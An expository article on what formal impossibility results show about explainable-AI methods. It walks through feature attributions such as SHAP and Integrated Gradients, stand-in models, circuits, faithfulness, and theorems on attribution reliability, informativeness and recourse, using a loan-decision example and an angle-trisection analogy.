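# Whether impossibility results limit explainable AI: what formal proofs do and do not show about explanation methods

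## What an impossibility theorem about explanations says

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most researchers in the field build methods that produce explanations. Others prove limits on such methods, for example that no explanation can have a certain set of properties, or that no algorithm can find an explanation quickly. What a theorem rules out depends on its exact wording, which relies on a few basic terms. Readers can easily misread such a proof as showing that nobody can explain AI systems at all, much as readers once took the 1969 theorems on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, to apply to neural networks in general.

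### One loan decision, explained three ways

Here, a model is the trained AI system that somebody wants to understand. We can sometimes treat it simply as a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input, but some purposes require looking at the network that computes the function. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and credit score and estimates the probability of repayment. The bank lends if the estimate is 0.5 or above, so it refuses a loan to an applicant whose estimate is 0.35. An explanation method is a procedure that takes the model, often together with one input such as this applicant's file, and returns something meant to help a person understand the model.

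A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. If the model's average output over past applicants is 0.60, an attribution might assign −0.20 to the credit score, −0.10 to the debts and +0.05 to the income. These add up to −0.25, the difference between the applicant's output of 0.35 and the average. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, guarantee that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on baseline inputs. SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, and Integrated Gradients usually uses a single reference example. The sum alone does not guarantee that a better credit score would have helped, which is what the applicant would probably like to conclude.

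The bank could also explain the refusal with a simpler model that stands in for the original. It might say that it refuses anyone with a credit score under 620 whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. People can apply such a rule themselves and measure its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same decision as the model. Attributions and stand-in models are closely related. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple linear model to the original in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

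Neither attributions nor stand-in models describe what happens inside the network. A circuit is a set of components and connections within the network that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. For the loan model, an analyst might claim that a handful of units compare debts with income and lower the output when the ratio is high. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses a common test, which replaces the activity everywhere outside the circuit with activity recorded on a contrasting input and checks whether the network still behaves as before. The proposed loan circuit passes if the model still refuses the applicant when everything outside those units carries the activity from a successful application. Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,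 Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with attributions, which identify the inputs that matter but not the computation that links them to the output.

### Faithfulness

All three explanations could sound right and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. If a loan officer tells the applicant that the problem was a short employment history, that explanation may be plausible, but it is unfaithful because this model never receives the employment history.

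Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can read a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A proof needs a more exact definition, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives one for complete faithfulness. The explanation must single out the model's behaviour on every input, and a suitable program must be able to compute the model's output probabilities, to any precision, from the explanation and the input. The second requirement excludes mere labels. For example, "Model 7" singles out the bank's model if no other model has that name, but nobody could work out a loan decision from it.

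None of the three loan explanations comes close to this standard. The attribution covers only one applicant, the circuit covers only one behaviour, and the two-line rule will almost certainly disagree with the model about at least one applicant. Whether that matters depends on what the applicant, the bank or a regulator needs the explanation for.

### Trisecting an angle

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind meets a stated set of demands for every case in a stated class. Angle trisection is a clear example. Greek geometers could divide any angle into two equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but dividing one into three was harder. Some angles can be trisected with these tools. A right angle can, because constructing a 60° angle inside it leaves 30°, a third of 90°. The University of St Andrews' *Trisecting an angle* gives 27° as a less obvious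 case. Nobody found a construction that works for an arbitrary angle.

Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there is none. Each permitted step with compass and straightedge amounts to solving an equation of degree one or two, whose coefficients come from lengths already drawn. It follows that any length one can reach from a unit length is the root of an irreducible polynomial, one that does not factor over the rational numbers, whose degree is a power of two. To trisect 60° one must construct a length equal to cos 20°. Writing x for cos 20°, the triple-angle formula gives

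8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This cubic does not factor over the rationals, so the degree is three, which is not a power of two. Therefore, no sequence of permitted steps can construct a 20° angle.

The problem becomes easy with two marks on the ruler, using a construction usually attributed to Archimedes. Draw a circle centered on the angle's corner B, and let A be the point where it cuts one side. Extend the other side backwards through B. Mark the ruler at two points one radius apart, and slide it, keeping its edge on A, until one mark lies on the circle at C and the other on the extended line at D. The angle at D is a third of the original. To see why, let b be the angle at D. CD and CB are both one radius long, so triangle BCD is isosceles and its angle at B is also b. Angle BCA is therefore 2b. Since BC and BA are equal, the angle at A is also 2b. The original angle is the exterior angle of triangle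 ABD at B, so it equals the sum of the angles at D and A, which is 3b.

A compass and straightedge can also trisect an angle approximately. One third equals 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 and so on, and repeated bisection produces each of these fractions of the angle. For a 60° angle, the first four terms give about 19.92°, and adding more terms brings the result arbitrarily close to 20°.

Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, observes that amateurs who keep trying to trisect angles tend to miss two things. The theorem shows that the problem is unsolvable by one type of method within a well-defined framework, not that it is unsolvable in general. And mathematicians have proved that no solution of that type exists, rather than merely failed to find one. Pappus, around AD 340, already held that the Greek tools could not trisect an angle even in principle,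 but he gave no proof and apparently did not think the claim needed one.

### Four questions to ask of a theorem

Each way around the trisection theorem changes one of its assumptions, or premises: which angles it covers, which tools it allows, or how exact the result must be. Theorems about explanations have premises of the same sort, and where a premise fails the theorem tells us nothing. One can find them by asking:

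- Which models does the theorem cover?
- Which explanations does it cover?
- What does it demand of those explanations?
- Does it hold for every model in the class, or only for some model?

Changing which models a theorem covers can reverse its result. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate models than the decision alone does. It proves that SHAP explanations are informative when the model is known to be a shallow decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), but not when it may be any decision tree. Impossibility results about attributions have to restrict the models somehow, because most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. For this reason, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues,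 2022) calls fully general results unobtainable.

Impossibility theorems that cover more kinds of explanation tend to set a stricter standard for them. Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers only attributions with two specific properties, and Suzuki and Wang point out that it does not limit explanation methods in general. Suzuki and Wang's own theorem covers explanations of any form, but it requires complete faithfulness, which existing methods do not aim for. Someone content with a partial explanation can therefore accept the theorem and keep using existing methods.

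### "Every" and "some"

Whether a theorem applies to every model or to at least one model causes the most confusion, because "explanation methods fail" can mean three quite different things in ordinary English.

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every method fails on some model | Each model may still have a method that works on it |
| Some model defeats every method | Other models may be easy to explain |
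| Every method fails on every model | Nothing, for the models, methods and demands in the theorem |

Suppose the bank also has a model that detects fraud. Method A explains the loan model but fails on the fraud model, and method B does the reverse. Each method fails on one model, but the bank can still explain both by choosing the right method for each. "Use A for loans and B for fraud" is itself a method, and it works on both models. So a theorem of the form "every method fails on some model" is much stronger if it also covers combined methods like this one.

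Sometimes the only difficulty is choosing the right program for each model. Suppose no algorithm can correctly answer a certain yes-or-no question for every model. The answer for any single model is still either yes or no, so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be right about that model. But no algorithm can choose correctly between those two programs for every model, because doing so would answer the original question.

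Han and colleagues prove a result with this order of "every" and "some", though about regions of input rather than models. For every stand-in that fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is some other neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best stand-in available. A rule that describes the bank's decisions on small loans may be badly wrong about mortgages. But the bank can still supply a separate rule for mortgages, and the theorem rules nothing out if the model is itself one of the simple models that may serve as stand-ins.

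The central step in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof shows that one model can be a counterexample for a whole class of methods at once, which is a stronger result than finding a different model for each method. The methods in this class are complete (the attributions add up to the gap from the baseline, as in the loan example) and linear (when features do not interact, each gets the attribution it would get alone). If the bank can use a rich enough class of models, one model could favour higher credit scores near this applicant's score and another could penalise them, yet every complete and linear method would give the credit score the same attribution in both. Replacing SHAP with Integrated Gradients would not help the applicant tell the two models apart.

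The claim that every explanation method fails on every model is true only when the demands placed on an explanation already guarantee failure. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any explanation with lower complexity than the model must differ from it on some input, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function and so have the same complexity. The result also covers simple models, but it does little harm there, because a perfect explanation of something like a scoring rule with three weights is already short.

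### Worst cases and typical cases

"On some input" may mean a single input. Rao distinguishes an explanation's worst-case error, its largest disagreement with the model on any input, from its expected error, the average disagreement over the inputs that are likely to occur. Suppose the bank's two-line rule matches the model on 99,999 of 100,000 equally likely applicants and gets the last one wrong. If a wrong decision counts as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 1 and the expected error is 0.00001. The expected error can never be larger than the worst-case error, so a guarantee that the worst-case error is small also applies to the expected error. But a proof that the worst-case error must be large does not rule out a tiny expected error.

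The same gap opens between models. Bilodeau and colleagues require a user's inference from an attribution to be reliable for all the models under consideration, which is the usual standard in statistical testing, and a few awkward models are enough to break a requirement like that. Whether banks ever train such models is a separate matter, and they address it separately, with an average-case proof for one simple family and with experiments. In geometry, too, the failure at 60° would have been enough to sink a general method of trisection even if every other angle had given way. (In fact almost all angles resist, but that takes a further argument.)

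Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for counterexamples has become unproductive. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so they expect every method to be unfaithful somewhere, and they think researchers learn little from showing this again for the latest method. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. That seems right as advice about evaluating methods, but it is less useful to someone who needs a guarantee for every applicant, for whom a worst-case theorem is the relevant kind.

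### Kinds of proof, and failures without proof

The impossibility results about explanations fall into four groups.

- Conflicts between demands: no method can have all of several desirable properties at once, even if it can have each of them separately.
- Bounds on length: a sufficiently faithful explanation of certain models cannot be short.
- Bounds on computing cost: an explanation exists, but finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so that no fast general algorithm exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.
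- Undecidability: no algorithm, however long it runs, answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly about every model.

Senthil Kumar notes that a circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all for a smaller circuit that still works, whereas one with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰. That is too many to test one by one, but proving that no quicker method exists requires a separate argument.

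An empirical limit is a failure that researchers observe in experiments with particular methods and models, without a proof that other methods must fail too. For example, *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how the circuit that a method finds can change substantially when researchers swap the examples of a concept for others with the same meaning, and proposes a method intended to make the circuit more stable. No proof about all possible methods rules out such a repair. Barez and colleagues list further limits of mechanistic analysis: it often finds only part of the mechanism, it scales poorly to large models, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. They call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

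They may well be right, but that is a forecast, and the lack of an impossibility proof does not show that a solution exists. Pappus was right about the limits of compass and straightedge some fifteen centuries before Wantzel proved them. An empirical limit is also not necessarily a milder problem for the people affected. Applicants have more to fear from a method that regularly misdescribes the models banks use than from a theorem whose only counterexample is a model no bank would train.

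## When feature attributions do no better than guessing

Researchers, like loan applicants, read attributions as a guide to what would change the output. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took attributions close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem shows that such inferences are not safe in general. Unless the user knows that the model is fairly simple, attributions alone cannot guarantee better answers than guessing about what would change the output, whether they come from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method with two common properties.

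### Completeness and linearity

Write f for the model, x for the input and X for an example drawn at random from the baseline. Completeness requires the attributions φ₁, …, φₚ of the p features to satisfy

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E stands for the average over the baseline. Linearity means that if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then feature j gets the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. The word "linear" describes the method here, and the functions fⱼ can be as curved as one likes.

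Together, completeness and linearity determine every attribution on such additive models. Linearity lets each fⱼ be treated as a separate one-feature model, and completeness then requires φⱼ to equal fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. All complete and linear methods therefore agree on additive models, though they may disagree when features interact.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline example b to the input and adds up the model's slope along the way:

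φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

If the model is smooth enough, these integrals add up to the total change in output, so the method is complete. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts with a baseline example, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes when feature j switches. It then averages that change over all orders and all baseline examples. In the formula, a set S has weight |S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p!, the share of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before j. The changes in any one order add up to f(x) − f(X), so SHAP is also complete.

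This is the marginal version of SHAP, which most software computes. The original 2017 definition is conditional: it averages only over examples that share the feature values already switched. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for the conditional version, but it would need a different proof.

### One feature, two opposite models

Suppose a model has a single feature, the input is 0, and the baseline is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Completeness then forces the attribution to be

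φ = f(0) − (f(−1) + f(1))/2.

The model f(t) = t gets 0 and so does f(t) = −t, although one rises and the other falls. We can also keep the model's behaviour near 0 and change its values further out, joining the pieces with straight lines:

| Model between −0.5 and 0.5 | f(−1) | f(1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: f(t) = t | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises: f(t) = t | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rises: f(t) = t | −1 | 3 | −1 |
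| Falls: f(t) = −t | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Falls: f(t) = −t | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Falls: f(t) = −t | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An attribution of 1 can occur whether the model's output rises or falls at the input. Models that are identical near the input can also have any attribution. Every entry in the last column follows from completeness alone.

Attributions can recover the slope of a model known to be a straight line, unless the input is exactly at the average of the baseline. The example puts it there, so f(t) = t and f(t) = −t both get an attribution of 0, as every straight line does. At an input of 0.5, the two lines get 0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives their slopes. But if the model may bend somewhere away from the input, we can again choose f(−1) and f(1) to produce any attribution we like, at 0.5 or anywhere else.

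### The theorem and its two assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The question is which of two behaviours the model shows when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The user answers by applying a rule, which may involve chance, to the attributions alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest across models with the second. Guessing always gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, and always giving the first answer scores 1 and 0.

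The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Feature j can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the δ-neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline has some probability in the part of that range outside the neighbourhood. When the baseline is the training data, one training example out there is enough.
- The class of possible models includes every function that has either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, can represent all such functions if they are large enough.

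Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

whatever rule the user applies.

The proof generalises the table. For each of the two behaviours, we can construct a model that depends only on feature j and adjust its slope outside the neighbourhood until the attribution is 0. The first assumption makes this possible by ensuring that the baseline has examples outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise changing the slope there would not affect the attribution. The second assumption ensures that the resulting model is in the class. Both models then have the same attributions, so the user's rule chooses the second behaviour with the same probability q for each. It is right about the first model with probability 1 − q and about the second with probability q. Specificity and sensitivity are measured in the worst case, so they cannot exceed these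 two probabilities, and their sum is at most 1.

Someone who knows only that a model is a reasonably large neural network cannot use the attributions to justify a better guarantee than guessing would give. Knowing more about the training data or the learning algorithm might help. The theorem does not imply that users will be wrong half the time. A rule could be right about 95 per cent of the networks that banks train and still score badly, because the definitions are based on the worst model.

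*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a paper on attributions that change under retraining, misreports Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Bilodeau and colleagues themselves prove that SHAP has both properties. Their theorem assumes the two properties and rules out a reliable inference from attributions that have them.

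### Average cases and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their average-case result for a simple family of models, f(t) = atⁿ − t, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution and n is at least 2. The input is 1, and the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. They prove that the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models.

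If n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or +0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which is the case for about 31 per cent of the models. This result depends on the proof's assumption that the baseline averages 0. With a single baseline example at 0.9, the signs would differ for fewer than 1 per cent of the models, so even in this family the reliability of an attribution depends heavily on the baseline.

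The experiments used five standard tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing and CIFAR-10's everyday objects). For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained their outputs on 20 test examples. They then asked whether increasing an individual feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output responds strongly to that feature.

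To find the true answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, varied the feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy. A user's answer to the first question depended on whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the answer to the second depended on whether its absolute value did. The researchers tried 40 thresholds so that a poor choice would not make a method look worse than it was.

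| Method | Tabular data | Image data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Near guessing in almost all tests | Near guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | Near guessing in almost all tests, with some effect of the baseline | Near guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Near guessing |

The methods in the last row use only the model's behaviour close to the input. The gradient is the slope there, SmoothGrad averages slopes at nearby points, and LIME fits a linear model to nearby outputs. Results were similar when the researchers varied the features by as little as 1 per cent or as much as 50 per cent of their range.

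The tabular results fit the theorem, since the local methods do not depend on distant baseline examples and sometimes did much better. On images, the local methods did no better than SHAP even though they are not complete and linear, so those two properties cannot fully explain the failure there. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are often quite simple, which would make their slopes more useful. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, while the SHAP software estimated its values by blocking out groups of pixels, so these tests are weaker evidence against SHAP than the tabular ones.

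### What still works

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that such questions are unanswerable. For a small enough change in a feature, the plain gradient separates models that respond noticeably from models that hardly respond, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail this test. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it.

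A user can also skip attributions and run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever raises the output by at least 0.01. If it does at some point, the output must already be above its starting value throughout the 0.01 before that point, which is a fifth of the range. Twenty queries chosen at random from the range will all miss that stretch with probability at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. If the feature has no effect, the test will never falsely report a rise.

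The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a response. This assumes that the response lies well inside the range tested; detecting one in a corner would take far more queries. Still, the method answers a question that attributions could not answer reliably, and it requires only a bound on how quickly the output can change. They point out that complete and linear attributions would remain unreliable even if their theorem assumed the same bound.

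Another response is to change the attribution method. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites the theorem as a formal statement that SHAP depends on the model's behavior far from the input being explained, and proposes a more local attribution based on variance. The theorem does not apply to such a method if it violates one of the theorem's premises, but that alone does not show that the method's attributions are reliable.

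### When an explanation is informative

A user may want to learn about the model without having a particular question in mind. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation adds anything to what the user already knew. Telling the applicant "the bank refused because its estimate was 0.35" is accurate and would satisfy many definitions of faithfulness, but it only repeats the output.

Their definition compares two sets of candidate models. Suppose the user knows that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees with at most three levels of tests. After seeing the output for one input, the user can discard every model in the class that gives a different output there. The remaining models form the first set. The second set contains only those that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first.

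Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function g in the set G that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average score of that best match:

Rₙ(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

A set of one function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches with random labels cancel out on average. A set that can fit any labels has high complexity. Ruling out a few models is therefore not enough to make an explanation informative. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is 0 almost everywhere, since the tree's output changes only in jumps. Learning that the gradient is 0 at the applicant's input rules out only the trees that jump exactly there, and the remaining trees fit random labels just as well.

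Under this definition, the usual methods fail on large model classes and succeed on smaller ones. The table also includes anchors and counterfactuals, which are explanations but not attributions. An anchor is a rule that covers the input, given together with the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision as the input. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different decision.

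| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |

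SHAP's failure is the most surprising, because SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over much of the input space. It fails because its values at one input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the n random points in a tiny region where no point shares a feature value with the input. It can then fit any labels on the random points while keeping the SHAP values and the average unchanged. A tree of limited depth has too few branches to do this when n is large, so fixing its SHAP values does restrict the labels it can fit.

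A limit on the slope alone does not make a gradient informative, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to the input. Adding a limit on how fast the slope changes makes the gradient informative about a whole neighbourhood. Alternatively, the developer can include a guarantee with the explanation that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant's input. The explanation is then informative for all differentiable functions of bounded slope.

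This resolves an apparent conflict between the two papers. One of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests concerns the model's behaviour right next to the input. Gradients pass it, but SHAP does badly because distant behaviour affects it. Günther and colleagues look for information about the model at other inputs, and they find gradients uninformative because gradients depend only on behaviour right next to the input.

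The title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* claims more than the paper's theorems establish. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor without exceptions is informative for decision trees of any depth, since it reveals the decision throughout a region. They also prove that a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is informative for all continuous functions, since every closer input must get the same decision as the applicant. They add that practical counterfactual software searches for a nearby example without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

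They also use "informative" more narrowly than in ordinary English. Suppose the bank's model adds up a separate function of each feature. SHAP then recovers exactly how much the credit score contributed to this applicant's estimate, compared with the average. Yet if those functions can be decision trees of any depth, the explanation counts as uninformative under the theorem. The applicant has learned something true about this estimate, but nothing about what a score ten points higher would contribute.

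Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that nobody can judge an explanation method on isolated cases, and that these methods examine the model at other inputs anyway. This reply is convincing for an applicant planning a new application or an auditor checking the bank's general policy, but less so for someone who only wants a breakdown of one estimate.

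The positive results have a weakness too, because they count an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all, however slightly. Let β be the limit on how fast the slope can change. When β = 0, the functions are straight lines, which the output and gradient determine completely. As β grows, the class approaches all differentiable functions, for which the gradient is uninformative. Nobody has shown at what value of β an explanation stops being useful in practice. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose slopes change slowly, so a class that is simple in this sense may still contain useful models.

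### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Other critics test attributions against a logical definition of importance. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output. They show that even exactly computed Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

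Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with just two yes-or-no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row, and all four rows are equally likely. When feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not.

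SHAP works with average outputs. With neither feature fixed, the average is 0.75. Fixing only feature 1 gives 1, fixing only feature 2 gives 1.25, and fixing both gives 1. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, for an average of 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, for an average of 0.25. The scores add up to 0.25, as completeness requires, but feature 1, which decides the output, gets no credit. Since the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same result.

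If we call the last two outputs a and b, feature 1 scores (4 − 3a − b)/8 and feature 2 scores (a − b)/8. Feature 1's score is exactly zero only when 3a + b = 4, which would be a coincidence. But feature 2 still gets the larger score after small changes to a and b, so the wrong ranking does not depend on that coincidence. It does not depend on the features being yes-or-no either, since Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same problem.

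*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. It leaves to further research how such functions are distributed, so this general proof does not show how often Shapley values misrank features in the models people use.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a reply from SHAP users, who acknowledge the method's limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in published discoveries and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. The researchers respond that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. The citations do not refute the counterexample, but a published discovery may also rest on evidence other than SHAP.

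A better defence is that SHAP correctly measures something else, namely how learning each feature's value moves the average prediction. In the example, learning feature 1 moves it up in one order and down by the same amount in the other, so its score is 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a similar view of attributions in general in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that the results have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline and the value function, which assigns a number to each set of fixed features, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. On this view the arithmetic in the example is sound, and the mistake is to read a score of 0 as "this feature did not matter". The defence supports the mathematics of SHAP better than its common use, because many people do read the score that way.

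Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value but replace the value function. Their function gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0, as their definition of relevance requires. For complex models, their tool, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee may fail on inputs outside the sample.

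They compared the rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, measuring the overlap among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small iris flower dataset, about 0.2 or below on several others, and 0 on MNIST. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often affects the ranking a great deal, but it does not show which ranking serves users better.

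The new scores also show only whether a feature matters, not whether the applicant should raise or lower it. The theorem does not cover them, because they add up to 1 instead of the gap between the output and the baseline average, and so are not complete in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use. But in the one-feature example at the start, f(t) = t and f(t) = −t would both score 1, so the applicant still would not know which way to change the feature.

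## Properties that no attribution method can combine

An applicant who asks which way to change a feature wants recourse, a change within reach that would alter the decision. The applicant probably also expects the advice to be robust, so that it would not change much if the file were slightly different. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method provides both, although either is easy to provide alone. These two properties conflict with each other, unlike the two in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so somebody has to decide which one to give up.

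### Why the advice has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues use the example of a model that automatically checks profile pictures. The model squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is at least about 5,961. This means the person must be, on average, at least about 77 levels brighter or darker than the background.

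Write d for the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the user can change d by up to 100 levels. If d is −50, darkening the person relative to the background can bring it below −77, but lightening the person can only bring it up to 50. The changes that work depend on d:

| Current value of d | Change that gets the picture accepted |
|---|---|
| Between −77 and −23 | Make the person darker |
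| Between −23 and 23 | Either |
| Between 23 and 77 | Make the person lighter |

An attribution for d is a single number whose sign indicates whether the user should make the picture darker or lighter. It must be negative just below −23 and positive just above 23. If it varies continuously with d, it has to pass through zero somewhere in between. A value of zero gives no advice, but every user in that range has a rejected picture that they could fix. So either the advice jumps from "darker" to "lighter" at some point, or some user who could have fixed their picture gets no advice.

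The general definition of recourse is permissive. Let T(x) be the set of inputs that the user can reach from x, by moving at most a distance δ, and that would satisfy the user. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

The attribution may have any length and point towards any successful change, and it may be anything when the user has no way to succeed. Robustness requires only that φ be continuous, so φ can still change very quickly. Even so, for any reach δ and almost any measure of what the user gains from a new output, there is a continuous model on which no attribution method meets both requirements. Switching between methods would therefore not help. Like the picture check, the model in the general proof has one value in the middle and another on both sides.

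SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous in the examples that Fokkema and colleagues work out, so they fail on recourse. They can fail at more than a single point. Suppose the model is f(x) = e^(−x²), the baseline is 0, and the user wants to lower the output. Integrated Gradients gives f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. A user at x = 2 who can move by 1 and follows this sign would go left, towards the peak, and raise the output. In the picture check, each method gave every pixel of one rejected picture the same attribution, which was zero for the gradient methods, slightly negative for SHAP, and strongly positive for one version of LIME. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly does not change the contrast.

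### When the conflict disappears

The picture check is a counterexample only when the user's reach is at least 77 and less than 154. With a reach of 50, darkening works only when d is at most −27, and lightening works only when d is at least 27. Users with d between these values cannot fix their pictures, so the advice can safely pass through zero there. With a reach of 154 or more, darkening works for every rejected picture, so the method can give everyone the same advice.

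Fokkema and colleagues characterise such cases exactly for models with one feature, and for users who can change only one of several features. Continuous advice that provides recourse exists if and only if we can assign a successful direction to everyone who needs one, in such a way that regions with different directions always have a gap between them. (A similar condition covers users who are already satisfied.)

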